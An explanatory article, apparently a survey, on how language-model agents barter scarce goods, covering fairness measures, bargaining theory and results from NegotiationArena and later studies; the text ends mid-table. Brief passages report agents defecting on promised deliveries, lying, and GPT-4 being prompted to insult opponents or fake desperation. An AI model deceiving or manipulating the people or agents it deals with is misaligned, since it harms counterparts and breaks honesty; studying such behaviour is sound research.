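# How language-model agents trade scarce resources: offers, acceptance and fairness

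## Barter, gains from trade and ways to measure a fair exchange

Barter is the exchange of goods for other goods, without money. It can leave both parties better off when each has plenty of something that the other lacks or values more. Economists have long studied barter between people. In the last few years, researchers have also begun to set up barter between agents built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They record what the agents offer, what they accept and how the gains are divided.

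An agent of this kind consists of a language model and a small program that runs the game. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly typical design. On each turn the program sends the model the rules, its objective, the holdings of both sides, its own value for each unit, the current offer and every message so far. The model replies in a fixed format. It can propose a swap, accept the current offer, or wait, which counts as declining, and it can attach a message for the other side. The program checks that neither side offers goods it does not hold, and carries out the exchange as soon as one side accepts. In most runs the two traders are copies of the same model, which researchers call self-play.

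In this design, the goods change hands as soon as an offer is accepted, so neither trader can cheat on delivery. In other experiments, agents agree to a trade first and deliver the goods in a separate step. An agent can then defect by failing to deliver what it promised, often after taking the other side's goods.

Trading software is older than language models. Cuayáhuitl, Keizer and Lemon (2015), in *Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network by trial and error to trade in Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players swap clay, wood, sheep and other resources. It won 53% of its games against three rule-based bots, while another rule-based bot playing in its place won 25%. But the network could choose only from 70 preset offers and three replies (accept, reject or counteroffer). A language model can offer any feasible bundle and argue for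 it in words, so it can also persuade and lie. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a shared test bed for this kind of trading in which each agent receives a set of resources and a goal.

### Two traders with opposite holdings

Suppose agent A starts with 4 units of good X and 1 unit of good Y. Agent B starts with 1 X and 4 Y. These starting holdings are their endowments. A values each X at 1 and each Y at 3, while B values each X at 3 and each Y at 1. Their endowments are complementary because each agent holds mostly the good that the other values more.

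With no deal, both keep what they have, which is worth 7 to each of them. What an agent gets without a deal is its outside option, and its gain from trade is whatever it ends up with beyond that. If A gives $x$ units of X and receives $y$ units of Y, the gains are

$$g_A = 3y - x, \qquad g_B = 3x - y, \qquad g_A + g_B = 2(x + y).$$

Swapping one X for one Y gains each side 2, swapping two for two gains each side 4, and swapping four for four gains each side 8. That last total of 16 is the largest any trade can produce, because each unit that moves to the agent who values it more adds 2 to the total (by the last formula), and the four-for-four swap moves all of them.

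A trade is win-win if both gains are positive. Here that holds whenever A receives more than a third of a Y but less than three Y for each X. This range is wide, and most of the bargaining is over rates within it. A trade is efficient if no further exchange could help one side without hurting the other. A two-for-two trade is win-win but not efficient, because both agents would gain from repeating it. Researchers often report realised gains, the total gain achieved as a percentage of the largest possible total. The two-for-two trade realises 50%.

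Efficiency is a weaker requirement than the largest total gain because the agents have no money. Suppose A gives B three X for four Y. A gains 9 and B gains 5, for a total of 14 out of a possible 16. A still has one X, which is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, so moving it to B would add the missing 2 points. But B has no Y left to offer in return, so the trade is efficient even though its total is below the maximum. With cash, B would buy the last X.

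Suppose B proposes two-for-two and A counters with one X for two Y. A's gain rises from 4 to 5, B's falls from 4 to 1, and the total drops from 8 to 6, because A keeps one X that is worth 1 to it and would have been worth 3 to B. A counteroffer is extractive if it raises the proposer's gain while lowering both the other side's gain and the total. Erdogan and colleagues found such counteroffers in several models of 2026. In the example, B is still better off than with no deal, so an observer who only checks whether the final trade was win-win will miss the extraction.

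The exchange with the largest total, four-for-four, gives A 8, while two X for four Y gives A 10 and B 2. So an agent that doesn't care about the other side still has a reason to pass over four-for-four if it expects the other side to accept an exchange that is worse for them.

### Goods that are useful only in pairs

Some goods are worth nothing alone, like a left shoe without the right one. Suppose A holds 4 X, B holds 4 Y, and each pair of one X and one Y is worth 1. Both outside options are now zero.

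Trading two X for two Y leaves each side with two pairs, for gains of 2 and 2. Trading one X for three Y leaves A with three pairs and B with one, for gains of 3 and 1. The total is 4 both times because these goods can make only four pairs. More generally, if A gives $x$ units of X and receives $4 - x$ units of Y, A ends with $4 - x$ pairs and B with $x$, so the exchange ratio only divides the gains. Any other trade makes fewer than four pairs. For example, a single one-for-one swap makes two pairs and leaves the other goods unused until the next swap.

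So the same lopsided ratio means different things in the two settings. A's push for a better ratio reduced the total value by 2 points when the goods were valued separately, but with paired goods it moves a pair from B to A and leaves the total unchanged, unless B refuses.

That refusal resembles a well-known one in economics, from the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a division of a fixed sum, and a responder either accepts it, so that both collect their shares, or refuses, so that both get nothing. Güth and two students ran the first experiments and published them in 1982, a history recounted in Güth and Kocher (2013), *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*. The most common offer is half, average offers are around 40 to 50%, and responders refuse nearly everything below 20%. Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, pooled figures from several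 meta-analyses: the mean offer was 41.5% of the sum, the mean smallest acceptable offer was 27.1%, and responders refused 16% of offers. These results differ from the standard prediction, which works backwards from the last move. A responder who cares only about money would accept any positive amount, so the proposer would offer the smallest one possible.

Trading one X for three Y would give B a quarter of the gains, slightly less than the smallest share that the average person in those data would accept. A person in B's position might well refuse, giving up a gain of 1 to deny A a gain of 3.

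In barter, each side brings half of the ingredients, whereas in the ultimatum game the experimenter provides the whole sum. This difference probably matters, because people judge a fair split by what they think each side has contributed. Güth and Kocher report that when Güth and Tietz auctioned off the two roles and proposers paid about twice as much as responders, equal splits almost vanished and responders got about a third of the sum. Two traders who contribute four units each have, if anything, a stronger case for an equal split than two strangers sharing a windfall. Barter agents can also usually make a counteroffer, so their refusals are less final.

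The 1982 experiments had a rarely mentioned second part that is closer to the X-and-Y example. The proposer divided two stacks of differently coloured chips, which had different cash values, into two bundles. The responder chose one bundle and the proposer took the other. Total earnings were no longer fixed, and players could reach equal earnings efficiently or wastefully, so the game separates a preference for equality from a preference for avoiding waste.

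### Four measures of a fair exchange

The crudest measure is equal units, under which a trade is fair if each side hands over the same number of goods. Anyone can check this from the public holdings without knowing how the agents value the goods. But because the measure ignores those values, a trade can count as fair even when one side gains far more than the other. In a one-for-one swap in one of the markets of Erdogan and colleagues, one agent gives up a good it values at 5 for one it values at 95, a gain of 90, while the other gives up a good it values at 45 for one it values at 55, a gain of 10.

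The equal-gains criterion compares $g_A$ and $g_B$ instead. *Decentralized Pure Exchange Processes on Networks* (2018) bases a trading rule on this criterion, under which two agents trade if and only if they split the gain in utility equally. In the market just described, an equal split requires the agent who cares less to receive seven units for every three it gives.

The third measure is the Nash product, $g_A \times g_B$, named after the mathematician John Nash for his work on bargaining. For a fixed total it is highest at an equal split, and it is zero when there is no deal. We can scale it from 0 to 1 by dividing it by its value when the largest possible total is split equally. The 3-to-1 division of shoe pairs then scores 0.75, so moderate inequality lowers the score fairly little.

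The Gini coefficient, familiar from statistics on national incomes, is for two parties

$$G = \frac{|g_A - g_B|}{2\,(g_A + g_B)}.$$

It runs from 0 for equal gains to 0.5 when one side takes everything.

| Exchange | A's gain | B's gain | Total | Equal units? | Nash product | Gini of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Goods valued separately* | | | | | | |
| One X for one Y | 2 | 2 | 4 | yes | 4 | 0 |
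| Two X for two Y | 4 | 4 | 8 | yes | 16 | 0 |
| One X for two Y | 5 | 1 | 6 | no | 5 | 0.33 |
| Three X for four Y | 9 | 5 | 14 | no | 45 | 0.14 |
| Four X for four Y | 8 | 8 | 16 | yes | 64 | 0 |
| *Goods useful in pairs* | | | | | | |
| Two X for two Y | 2 | 2 | 4 | yes | 4 | 0 |
| One X for three Y | 3 | 1 | 4 | no | 3 | 0.25 |

With the paired goods, all four measures rank two-for-two highest. With separately valued goods, they disagree. Equal units, equal gains and the Gini coefficient all rank one X for one Y above three X for four Y, yet both agents are better off under the second exchange, where B gains 5 instead of 2. Only the Nash product ranks these two exchanges as the traders would. But it also ranks one X for two Y (5) above one-for-one (4), although B's gain is halved, because it rewards a larger total as well as an even split. A high Nash product therefore does not show whether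 fairness or productivity produced it.

The Gini coefficient depends on whether it is computed on final holdings or on gains from trade. After a trade of one X for two Y, A's goods are worth 12 to A and B's are worth 8 to B, so the coefficient is 0.10 for final holdings but 0.33 for gains. If the agents never trade, each keeps goods worth 7 and the coefficient for final holdings is 0. A low coefficient for final holdings may therefore mean only that the agents traded little.

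The other is scale. If B's values were 30 and 10 instead of 3 and 1, B would make the same choices, but a two-for-two trade would gain A 4 and B 40, which is very unequal by both equal gains and the Gini coefficient. The ranking by Nash product would stay the same, since every product would grow tenfold. Equal gains and the Gini coefficient only make sense if the two sides' values share a unit, as they do when points convert into the same money. Erdogan and colleagues deal with this by making each agent's two values add up to 100.

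### When to accept

The simplest rule for answering an offer is to accept anything better than the outside option. When the offer is final, as it is for the responder in the ultimatum game, this rule is exactly right for an agent that cares only about its own goods, because rejecting the offer cannot lead to a better one.

Earlier on, B can do better by refusing. Suppose B is offered one X for two Y, a trade worth 1 to it. B thinks that if it refuses, it will get two-for-two, worth 4, with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing. Refusing is then worth $4p$ on average, which exceeds 1 whenever $p$ is above a quarter. If B hopes for four-for-four, worth 8, it breaks even at a probability of one in eight. Refusing is risky because in many of these games a counteroffer replaces the old offer, which may not return.

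A self-interested agent should accept less when waiting shrinks the sum to be divided. Güth and Kocher describe a two-round game in which the sum falls to a quarter of its size if the responder refuses and makes the next offer. The responder can then get at most that quarter, so a self-interested one should accept anything above it in the first round. Human players of such games mostly do not reason this way. One study tracked what they looked at and found that they made their early offers without checking the size of the later sums. Future dealings are a reason to hold out, because an agent that accepts bad terms today invites them tomorrow. If there are other partners in the market, the agent should include their likely offers in its outside option. When each good is a single indivisible item, there may be no ratio to adjust, so the agent has little to gain by holding out.

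All this makes refusals hard to interpret. An agent that turns down a small gain might object to the inequality or might be holding out for more, and the transcript looks the same either way. Erdogan and colleagues also tell their agents not to accept an offer merely because it brings a gain, to prefer a better counteroffer that the other side would probably take, and to treat the other side's welfare only as a clue to what it will accept. An agent that refuses a lopsided offer in mid-negotiation under that prompt is following its instructions. A refusal at the final message, by an agent that can see it would gain by accepting, is much better evidence of something like the human distaste for unfair shares.

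### Private values and trades that never happen

So far, both agents could see everything. In most experiments and most real deals, values are private, meaning each side knows its own and can at best guess the other's.

Suppose A learns only that B prefers X to Y. A can then be sure that B would gain by trading Y for an equal number of X, but it can't be sure about a trade in which B gives two Y for one X. B's true values are 3 for X and 1 for Y, so B would gain 1 from that trade, but B would lose 1 if the values were 3 and 2. This is one reason an agent might keep proposing one-for-one swaps even if it has no sense of fairness.

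The agents can ask each other how much they value X and Y, but the answers are cheap talk, meaning statements that an agent can make freely and that nobody enforces or verifies. B has a motive to say that it values Y highly, so as to get more X for each unit, and A has the same motive with X. If A insists on two Y for every X, and B insists on two X for every Y, they won't trade, although a one-for-one swap would have gained them 2 each.

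Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller with one object and one buyer with money, each uncertain about the other's value, where the ranges of possible values overlap. They proved that, in a broad class of such cases, no bargaining rules can guarantee a sale every time the buyer values the object more, unless somebody must take part at an expected loss or an outsider contributes money. The result covers haggling by message as well as sealed bids, because one can restate any bargaining game, together with the strategies its players settle on, as a procedure in which both do best by reporting their values honestly.

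In their standard example, both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To make both sides honest, the rules would have to give each of them the full gain from the trade, which is twice the gain available, and the outsider's subsidy has to cover the difference. Without a subsidy, the best possible rules allow a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. One simple game achieves this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. A seller with value 0.5 then asks about 0.58 and a buyer with value 0.7 bids 0.55, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have produced a gain of 0.2. About 44% of the beneficial sales fail this way, but they are the ones with small gains, so only about 16% of the possible gains are lost.

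It is not clear how much of this carries over to agents swapping X for Y, because the theorem concerns money and a single object, and it needs values that can fall anywhere in their range. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 captures all the possible gains. Experiments that draw values from a short list are sometimes closer to that case. More generally, *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains, provided the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. A convention of swapping one for one is the barter version of a fixed price, so agents can lie only about whether they want to trade and how much.

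Whether trade can be efficient also depends on who owns what. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends the analysis to two goods. If each side owns one of them and the goods are complements, meaning they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, fully efficient trade becomes possible despite private values. Each owner will pay more to complete the set than the other needs in order to sell. If the goods are substitutes, fully efficient trade is again impossible. Complementary goods are different from complementary endowments, which describe who holds what. A and B have complementary endowments in the first example even though a unit of X is worth the same to each of them with or without Y. The traders in the paper can pay each other money, so the result does not apply directly to a trade between four left shoes and four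 right ones, but it suggests that private values are a smaller obstacle there than disagreement over how to split the gains.

### The Sugarscape rule as a benchmark

The trade rule in Sugarscape, a simulation that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996, shows what two traders can achieve without lying, persuasion or tactics. Sugarscape's simple agents move around a grid, collect sugar and spice, consume both at their own rates, and die when they run out. *The Specification of Sugarscape* (Kehoe, 2015) sets out the trade rule formally.

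Two neighbours each compute an exchange rate, the number of units of spice that one more unit of sugar is worth to them. An agent with plenty of spice and little sugar has a high rate. If the rates are equal, they stop. Otherwise the agent with the higher rate gives spice and receives sugar. The price is the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the square root of their product. The trade goes through only if it makes both agents better off and the rate that was higher does not fall below the other. After each trade they start again. For example, suppose two agents have equal appetites for sugar and spice, and one has 8 spice and 2 sugar while the other has 2 spice and 8 sugar. Their rates are 4 and ¼, so the price is 1 unit of spice per unit of sugar. Three one-for-one swaps leave each with 5 spice and 5 sugar, and trading ends because their rates are equal.

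The rule gives the same price in the first example. One Y is worth three X to A and a third of an X to B, so the geometric mean is 1. These values don't change as goods move, so the agents swap one for one until they run out. They finish at four-for-four and gain 8 each, the largest total gain possible. Language-model agents that settle at two-for-two gain half as much as this five-line rule achieves, though the rule uses both sides' true rates, which is a large advantage.

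The Sugarscape rule is less convincing as a standard of fairness. In the market with values of 5 and 95 against 45 and 55, equal units sets the price at one for one, equal gains at about 2.3 for one, and the Sugarscape rule at about 3.9 for one. The Sugarscape price gives the agent with the weaker preference between the two goods more than twice the other's gain. For goods that are useful only in pairs, the rule has no sensible price, because A loses nothing by giving away its spare X and B loses nothing by giving away its spare Y.

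## The resource exchange game in NegotiationArena and its later versions

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* introduced the exchange game in 2024. One agent starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other starts with 5 of X and 25 of Y. Several later studies, including Erdogan and colleagues' work on disclosure, use the same game or change only its values.

Each agent sees only its own stock. Its prompt, given in full in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, sets the goal of maximising its total resources and adds that more resources are always better in general and that no further rounds will follow. The agents alternate for at most eight turns. On each turn, an agent restates its stock and goal, reasons in private, and sends a message with an acceptance or a new offer in whole units. The program removes the stock, goal and reasoning before passing on the reply. The first acceptance ends the game,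 so the agents make at most one exchange and cannot build a large trade from small ones.

The designers deliberately did not tell the agents what an X or a Y is worth, expecting that some models would diversify and others would accumulate a single good.

### GPT-4 and Claude 2 as traders

The 2024 study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, so its results are now out of date. Each ordered pair of models played 60 games. An agent won if it got more items than the other. The study counted games with no trade, or with an exchange of equal numbers of items, as ties and left them out of the win rates.

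The agent that moved second usually won. When Claude 2.1 opened, GPT-4 won 76% of the games that had a winner, and when GPT-4 opened, Claude 2.1 won 72%. The second player won most of the decided games in nine of the twelve pairings, and the three exceptions all had GPT-3.5 moving second. This may be because the opener has to propose a trade without knowing what the other agent holds, while the responder can accept terms that favour it and counter the rest. But the margins were small, with the second player's average result ranging from a loss of 0.48 items to a gain of 2.45 on a starting stock of 30.

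GPT-3.5 won only a third of the decided games when it moved second against GPT-4, but it still finished 0.82 items ahead on average. The margin of error is 1.2 items either way, so the true average could be zero. GPT-4 may have lost less often but by larger margins. It often wrote that it wanted to diversify its portfolio, and it would offer 10 X for 3 Y, a net loss of seven items. In one game it reasoned that ending with 11 X and 18 Y would be better than its starting 30 items. That is one item fewer, but the trade would make sense for an agent that values a balanced stock.

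The researchers also had GPT-4 move second against an ordinary copy of itself, with instructions either to be cunning and insult its opponent or to fake desperation and beg. Over 80 games per pairing, both characters raised its win rate and its average result in the exchange game. The risk of insulting the opponent was clearer in another of the platform's games, in which two agents split $100 over several turns. The cunning agent won 82% of the decided games, but more negotiations collapsed, so its average take stayed at about $49, the same as without the insults.

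That game also produced the study's best evidence on acceptance. In a one-shot version with 10 units to divide, GPT-4 accepted almost any positive share, as a purely self-interested responder would. Its reasoning sometimes named the ultimatum game, so it may have been reciting the textbook answer. In a version with one more turn, the other player made the last offer and GPT-4 gave the last reply. Refusing still meant getting nothing, yet GPT-4 accepted small shares much less often than large ones. Since no turns were left for a counteroffer, GPT-4 must either have objected to the unequal split or failed to see that the game was ending.

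The study is most often cited for anchoring, the pull of the first price on the final one. This finding comes from a third game, in which a seller and a buyer haggle over one object. Across 100 games between copies of GPT-4, the opening and final prices had a rank correlation of 0.716. Part of this correlation is unsurprising, because the seller's cost varied between games and a higher cost gives a seller good reason to both open and settle higher. The agents also tended to split the difference between the last two prices, even where this made no sense. When the researchers had the buyer value the object at about ten times its cost, the buyer answered the seller's first price with a higher one in 41% of games, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer.

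The study did not measure whether first offers anchored the final terms in the exchange game. The agent that made the first offer usually lost, so if there was any anchoring, it did not help that agent.

### The 2025 rerun

In *The Illusion of Rationality* (December 2025), Ríos, Manrique and colleagues ran the same three games with the same prompts on newer models: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They wanted to know whether better general reasoning had made the models bargain alike and without bias. In the price game, each model played 120 games as buyer and 120 as seller, with 20 in each role against each of the six models. For the exchange game, they followed the 2024 set-up and did not report a separate number of games.

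Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. In the exchange game, it consistently outperformed the other models when it moved first, although moving first had been the losing position in 2024. When it proposed splits of money to GPT-4.1 mini, it kept 83.35 on average, presumably out of 100 as in the original game. In the price game, only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a poor buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles. The models had therefore not converged on one way of bargaining.

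The evidence for the biases again comes from the price game. Over 100 self-play games per model, opening and final prices had a rank correlation of about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sellers with a wide range of costs also opened at 50 or another multiple of five.

These two findings partly overlap. Ríos and colleagues measured both the opening price and the final price on a scale where 0 is the seller's cost and 1 is the most the buyer would pay. The same cost and limit enter both numbers, so the two would correlate even if every seller asked 50 and every sale closed at 45. A lower cost, for example, would raise both. This makes the correlation weaker evidence than it looks. However, the final price usually lay close to the opening price, which does support their reading because it means buyers conceded most of what sellers asked for.

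### Why a count of items cannot show a win-win trade

Ríos and colleagues define an agent's payoff in the exchange game as the net change in the number of items it holds. If the first agent gives $x$ units of X and receives $y$ units of Y, the payoffs are

$$R_1 = y - x, \qquad R_2 = x - y, \qquad R_1 + R_2 = 0.$$

If every item counts as one point to both agents, a trade only moves points between them, so one agent's gain is always the other's loss. An equal swap, whether one for one or twenty for twenty, scores zero for both, the same as no deal. Neither agent holds anything that the other values more, even though their stocks look complementary.

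The 2024 scoring has the same property. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* describes the payoff as the number of resources an agent has after the trade, but agents start with 30 items and the reported averages lie between −0.48 and 2.45, so the averages must be net changes. The paper also counts both equal swaps and games with no trade as ties.

An agent that wanted as many items as possible would refuse any trade in which it gave more than it got. Two such agents would either swap equal numbers or not trade, and both would score zero. Every nonzero score in these tables therefore comes from trades that one side should have refused if it wanted only to maximize its item count. When Gemini 2.5 Pro came out ahead, its partners had given more items than they received. They may have miscounted, given in to pressure, or wanted a more even mix of goods. The payoffs look the same in each case, so they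 are poor evidence that strong models exploit weak ones in barter. The money games provide better evidence because their rules give every player the same goal.

### The same stocks with private values

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, kept the stocks and gave each unit a value. An agent values each unit of its plentiful good at 0.5 and each unit of its scarce good at 2.5, and it does not know the other's values. Its reward is the change in the total value of its holdings:

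$$g_1 = 2.5y - 0.5x, \qquad g_2 = 2.5x - 0.5y, \qquad g_1 + g_2 = 2(x + y).$$

Now the endowments are complementary, and every unit traded adds 2 to the total. Both agents gain whenever the first receives more than 0.2 Y and less than 5 Y for each X it gives up. The table shows some trades scored both ways, with the first agent's result listed first.

| First agent gives | First agent receives | Change in number of items | Gain with private values |
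|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 X | 1 Y | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| 10 X | 3 Y | −7 / +7 | 2.5 / 23.5 |
| 5 X | 25 Y | +20 / −20 | 60 / 0 |
| 25 X | 25 Y | 0 / 0 | 50 / 50 |

The offer of 10 X for 3 Y, which made GPT-4 look foolish in 2024, is generous here but benefits both sides. The exchange with the largest total, 25 for 25, does not show up in the count.

The fourth trade in the table is the best that the first agent can get from a partner that refuses to take a loss. It gives the first agent only 10 points more than the full exchange, and gives the partner 50 fewer. Even a completely selfish agent therefore does better by trading a lot in this game, and once the trade is large, it has fairly little to gain by pushing for better terms. A model can fail by trading too little, which the older scoring could not detect.

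### Simulating the other side before making an offer

Liu and colleagues had two agents play the game repeatedly to test whether an agent could learn from past games without further training. They first tried only showing the agents their history. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash played 20 rounds of the price game, with seven different prompts tried for each copy, including the cunning and desperate ones from 2024. In most pairings, results were about the same in the last five rounds as in the first five. No prompt was best against all the others, so the success of begging against GPT-4 doesn't show that it is a good general strategy.

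They also proved that no strategy can be best against every opponent, but the proof relies on an opponent that makes a deal only after receiving one particular message, like a password. Few real traders behave like that, so the comparison of prompts is more informative.

Their own method adapts fictitious play, an idea from 1951 for games that people play many times. A player counts how often its opponent has made each move, treats those frequencies as a forecast, and picks the best reply to the forecast. If the opponent has made a move 3 times in 10 rounds, the forecast gives that move a probability of 30%. This does not work directly for negotiation in words, because the opponent almost never sends the same message twice. Liu and colleagues replaced the counting with a language model that imitates the opponent. On each of its turns the agent goes through these steps:

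1. It reviews the earlier games and brainstorms several different strategies, normally five. For each one it writes a concrete offer and message.
2. A second language model receives the rules, all the earlier games and the current one. It summarises how the opponent tends to behave and then replies in the opponent's role. Where it is unsure, it assumes the reply that suits the agent best, which encourages the agent to test ambitious offers.
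3. For each of the five candidates, the agent and the imitation play the negotiation through to the end, and the program records what the agent would earn.
4. The agent sends the candidate that earned the most in simulation. When the real opponent has replied, the process starts again.

Liu and colleagues also proved that the most an agent can lose by relying on an imitation of its opponent grows in proportion to the sum of the imitation's errors over the opponent's turns. In the price game, they compared the imitation with the real opponent and found that the imitation got better at picking out the best candidate as the history grew.

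The next table shows how much an agent's reward in the exchange game changed compared with the same model playing without help. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also saw the history of past games. The second column of results is for a variant that uses less computation, in which the model imagines all the future turns within a single response. In the third, the agent uses the separate imitation but draws its candidates independently, without brainstorming strategies first.

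| Model and position | Built-in thinking mode | Imagined within one response | Imitation, independent candidates | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, first | +27.5 | +16.8 | +28.0 | +30.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, second | −0.7 | −11.2 | +0.2 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3, first | −7.2 | −4.5 | +2.0 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3, second | +16.9 | +9.2 | +26.1 | +29.7 |
| Llama 3.3, first | – | −16.3 | +6.0 | +13.3 |
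| Llama 3.3, second | – | +10.3 | +7.9 | +6.1 |

The full method did best in every row except the last, though many of the differences between columns are within the margins of error. The largest improvement was about 31 points, for Claude Sonnet 4 moving first. If the partner never accepts a loss, the agent can earn at most 60, so without help it must have averaged less than 30, compared with the 50 it would have earned from the full exchange. It was probably leaving most of the available trade undone, and much of the improvement could have come from trading more without taking anything from the partner.

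Joint welfare, which Liu and colleagues measured as the total value of both agents' holdings, was also highest when both agents used the method. Each agent simulated only its own reward and had no instruction to consider the other's, so in this game better selfish planning on both sides increased the total. The total doesn't show how evenly the agents shared it, and the result depends on values that make a large trade attractive to both. In a game scored by the number of items, the same planning could only have moved items from one agent to the other.

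### Why a model of the other side is not enough

Comparisons by Liu and colleagues suggest that it is at most partly right to say that agents trade badly because they don't understand their partners, and that a good model of the partner would fix this.

The clearest case is Qwen3 as a buyer in the price game. With the imitation of its opponent and independently drawn candidate offers, it earned 1.6 points more than without help, barely more than the margin of error. With the same imitation and brainstormed strategies, it earned 10 points more than without help. The two setups differed only in the offers it tested on the imitation. Predicting the replies well helps little when the agent is choosing among five versions of the same mediocre offer.

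Liu and colleagues also tested their simulating agent against agents that estimated the opponent's private cost or budget and added the estimate to their own prompts. The simulating agent did better. An estimate of the other side's values rules out some hopeless offers, but the agent still has to work out how much to ask for first and when to give way.

Telling a model to imagine the whole negotiation within one response does not seem to be enough either. Doing so lowered the reward in three of the six rows of the table, by 16 points for Llama 3.3 moving first. A model that writes both sides of a conversation at once can easily write a partner that agrees with it. This would explain why a separate imitation that has to answer one turn at a time does better, but Liu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

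### Training on wheat, wood, sheep, brick and ore

Another way to get better traders is to change the model itself. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained small language models by reinforcement learning. A model plays many games against itself, and training makes the moves that led to good results more likely. One of their games is similar to the exchange game and has five goods: wheat, wood, sheep, brick and ore. Each player has private values for the goods and can offer bundles of them. The two players take ten turns in total.

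The impasse in the title is a failure of training, not a negotiation that ends without a deal. Ordinary self-play compares each result with the average of recent results and reinforces whatever did better. After brief exploration, nearly all the games began to end the same way. Each result then equalled the average, so there was nothing to reinforce and the model stopped learning. It had learned the rules, and its games were getting longer and its training rewards higher, but its win rate against a fixed outside opponent, Gemini 2.0, was falling.

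Wang and colleagues detect this state with two measures. One is the variety of results, $H$, which runs from 0 when all games end alike to 1 when wins, draws and losses are equally common. The other compares a fast-moving average of rewards, $b_{\text{fast}}$, with a slow-moving one, $b_{\text{slow}}$. If the two agree, the rewards have stopped changing. The strength of the correction is

$$\lambda = \left(1 - \tanh\left|b_{\text{fast}} - b_{\text{slow}}\right|\right)\sqrt{1 - H},$$

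which approaches 1 only when rewards are stable and results are uniform. Training then compares the common result with the highest fast average so far and rare results with the lowest. Suppose that nearly every game is a draw, worth 0, and that the fast average has ranged from −0.4 to 0.3. At full strength, a draw now counts as −0.3, so training discourages it. A rare win counts as 1.4 instead of 1, and a rare loss as −0.6 instead of −1. The model moves away from its habit and tries other things.

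The correction raised win rates, but the gains shrank when the game changed. Wang and colleagues tested the trained models against GPT-5.1 and the small "flash-lite" versions of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. The 4-billion-parameter model won 32% of these trading games, compared with 21% for the best rival training method and 1% before training. The 8-billion-parameter model also won 32%. Draws count as games not won, so the models did not necessarily lose the other 68%. When the researchers drew new values for the goods in every game and cut the length to six turns, the win rates fell to 15% and 17%. In the standard game the goods always have the same order of value, from ore down to wheat, so the models had probably learned that order as well as how to bargain.

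This learning may have had little to do with finding good trades. The reward was +1 for the player that came out ahead, −1 for the other and 0 for a draw, and the prompt told the model that it was playing a zero-sum game. Yet both players can gain from a trade, because they value the goods differently. In two sample hands from the paper, one player values wood at 9 and brick at 25, and another values them at 12 and 20. If the first gave the second two wood for one brick, the first would gain 7 and the second would gain 4. Training would still count the game as a win for one and a loss for the other, unless they tied. A player would earn the same +1 from a trade that hurt both, as long as it hurt the opponent more. In the 2024 game, scoring by the number of items removed the gains from trade. Private values restored those gains in this version, but the win-or-lose reward does not reflect them.

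A transcript that Wang and colleagues present as an example of effective reasoning suggests that the trained model had not fully mastered even its own side of the exchange. The opponent offers three wood for two ore. The model correctly calculates that the wood is worth 36 to it and the ore 80, and notes that the ore is worth more. It then concludes that accepting will raise the value of its holdings, accepts, and loses 44 points.

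## Coloured chips traded by people, language models and Bayesian agents

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave every chip in their barter game a money value. This let them measure gains from trade, which a count of items or a win-or-lose score cannot do. They ran the same games with people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents, so the results are directly comparable.

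Three players each start with ten green chips and ten chips of every other colour in play. The simplest version has only green and red chips, the next adds blue, and the last also adds purple. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For each of the other colours, the program draws a separate private value for each player, between $0.10 and $1.00. Since all players start with the same chips, they can gain from trade only because they value the colours differently.

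The game has three rounds of three turns, and each player proposes one trade per round. The proposer asks for a quantity of one colour and offers a quantity of another in return. The other two players accept or decline privately and at the same time. If both accept, a random draw decides which of them trades. Players can see all holdings and past trades but cannot send messages, so offers and answers are their only clues to what the others want.

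Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people, who played in groups of three. Each group played two games, making 144 games split equally between the three versions. Participants received their gains in cash on top of a $4 fee. Groups of three GPT-4o agents, three Gemini 1.5 Pro agents or three Bayesian agents then played the same games with the same values. No group mixed different kinds of trader.

The prompt instructed the language models to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade that would lose them money. When a model received an offer, the prompt also included how much accepting would change its wealth, but when it made an offer, it had to work out its own gain. People, by contrast, saw on their screens what their chips would be worth after the trade, both when they answered an offer and when they made one.

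### One offer and three private values

Suppose a red chip is worth $0.90 to A, $0.30 to B and $0.60 to C. If A gives $x$ green chips for $y$ red ones, the gains in dollars are

$$g_A = 0.90y - 0.50x, \qquad g_B = 0.50x - 0.30y, \qquad g_C = 0.50x - 0.60y,$$

where only the player who trades with A receives a gain.

| A gives | A asks for | A's gain | B's gain if B trades | C's gain if C trades |
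|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 green | 1 red | $0.40 | $0.20 | −$0.10 |
| 4 green | 4 red | $1.60 | $0.80 | −$0.40 |
| 10 green | 10 red | $4.00 | $2.00 | −$1.00 |
| 9 green | 10 red | $4.50 | $1.50 | −$1.50 |
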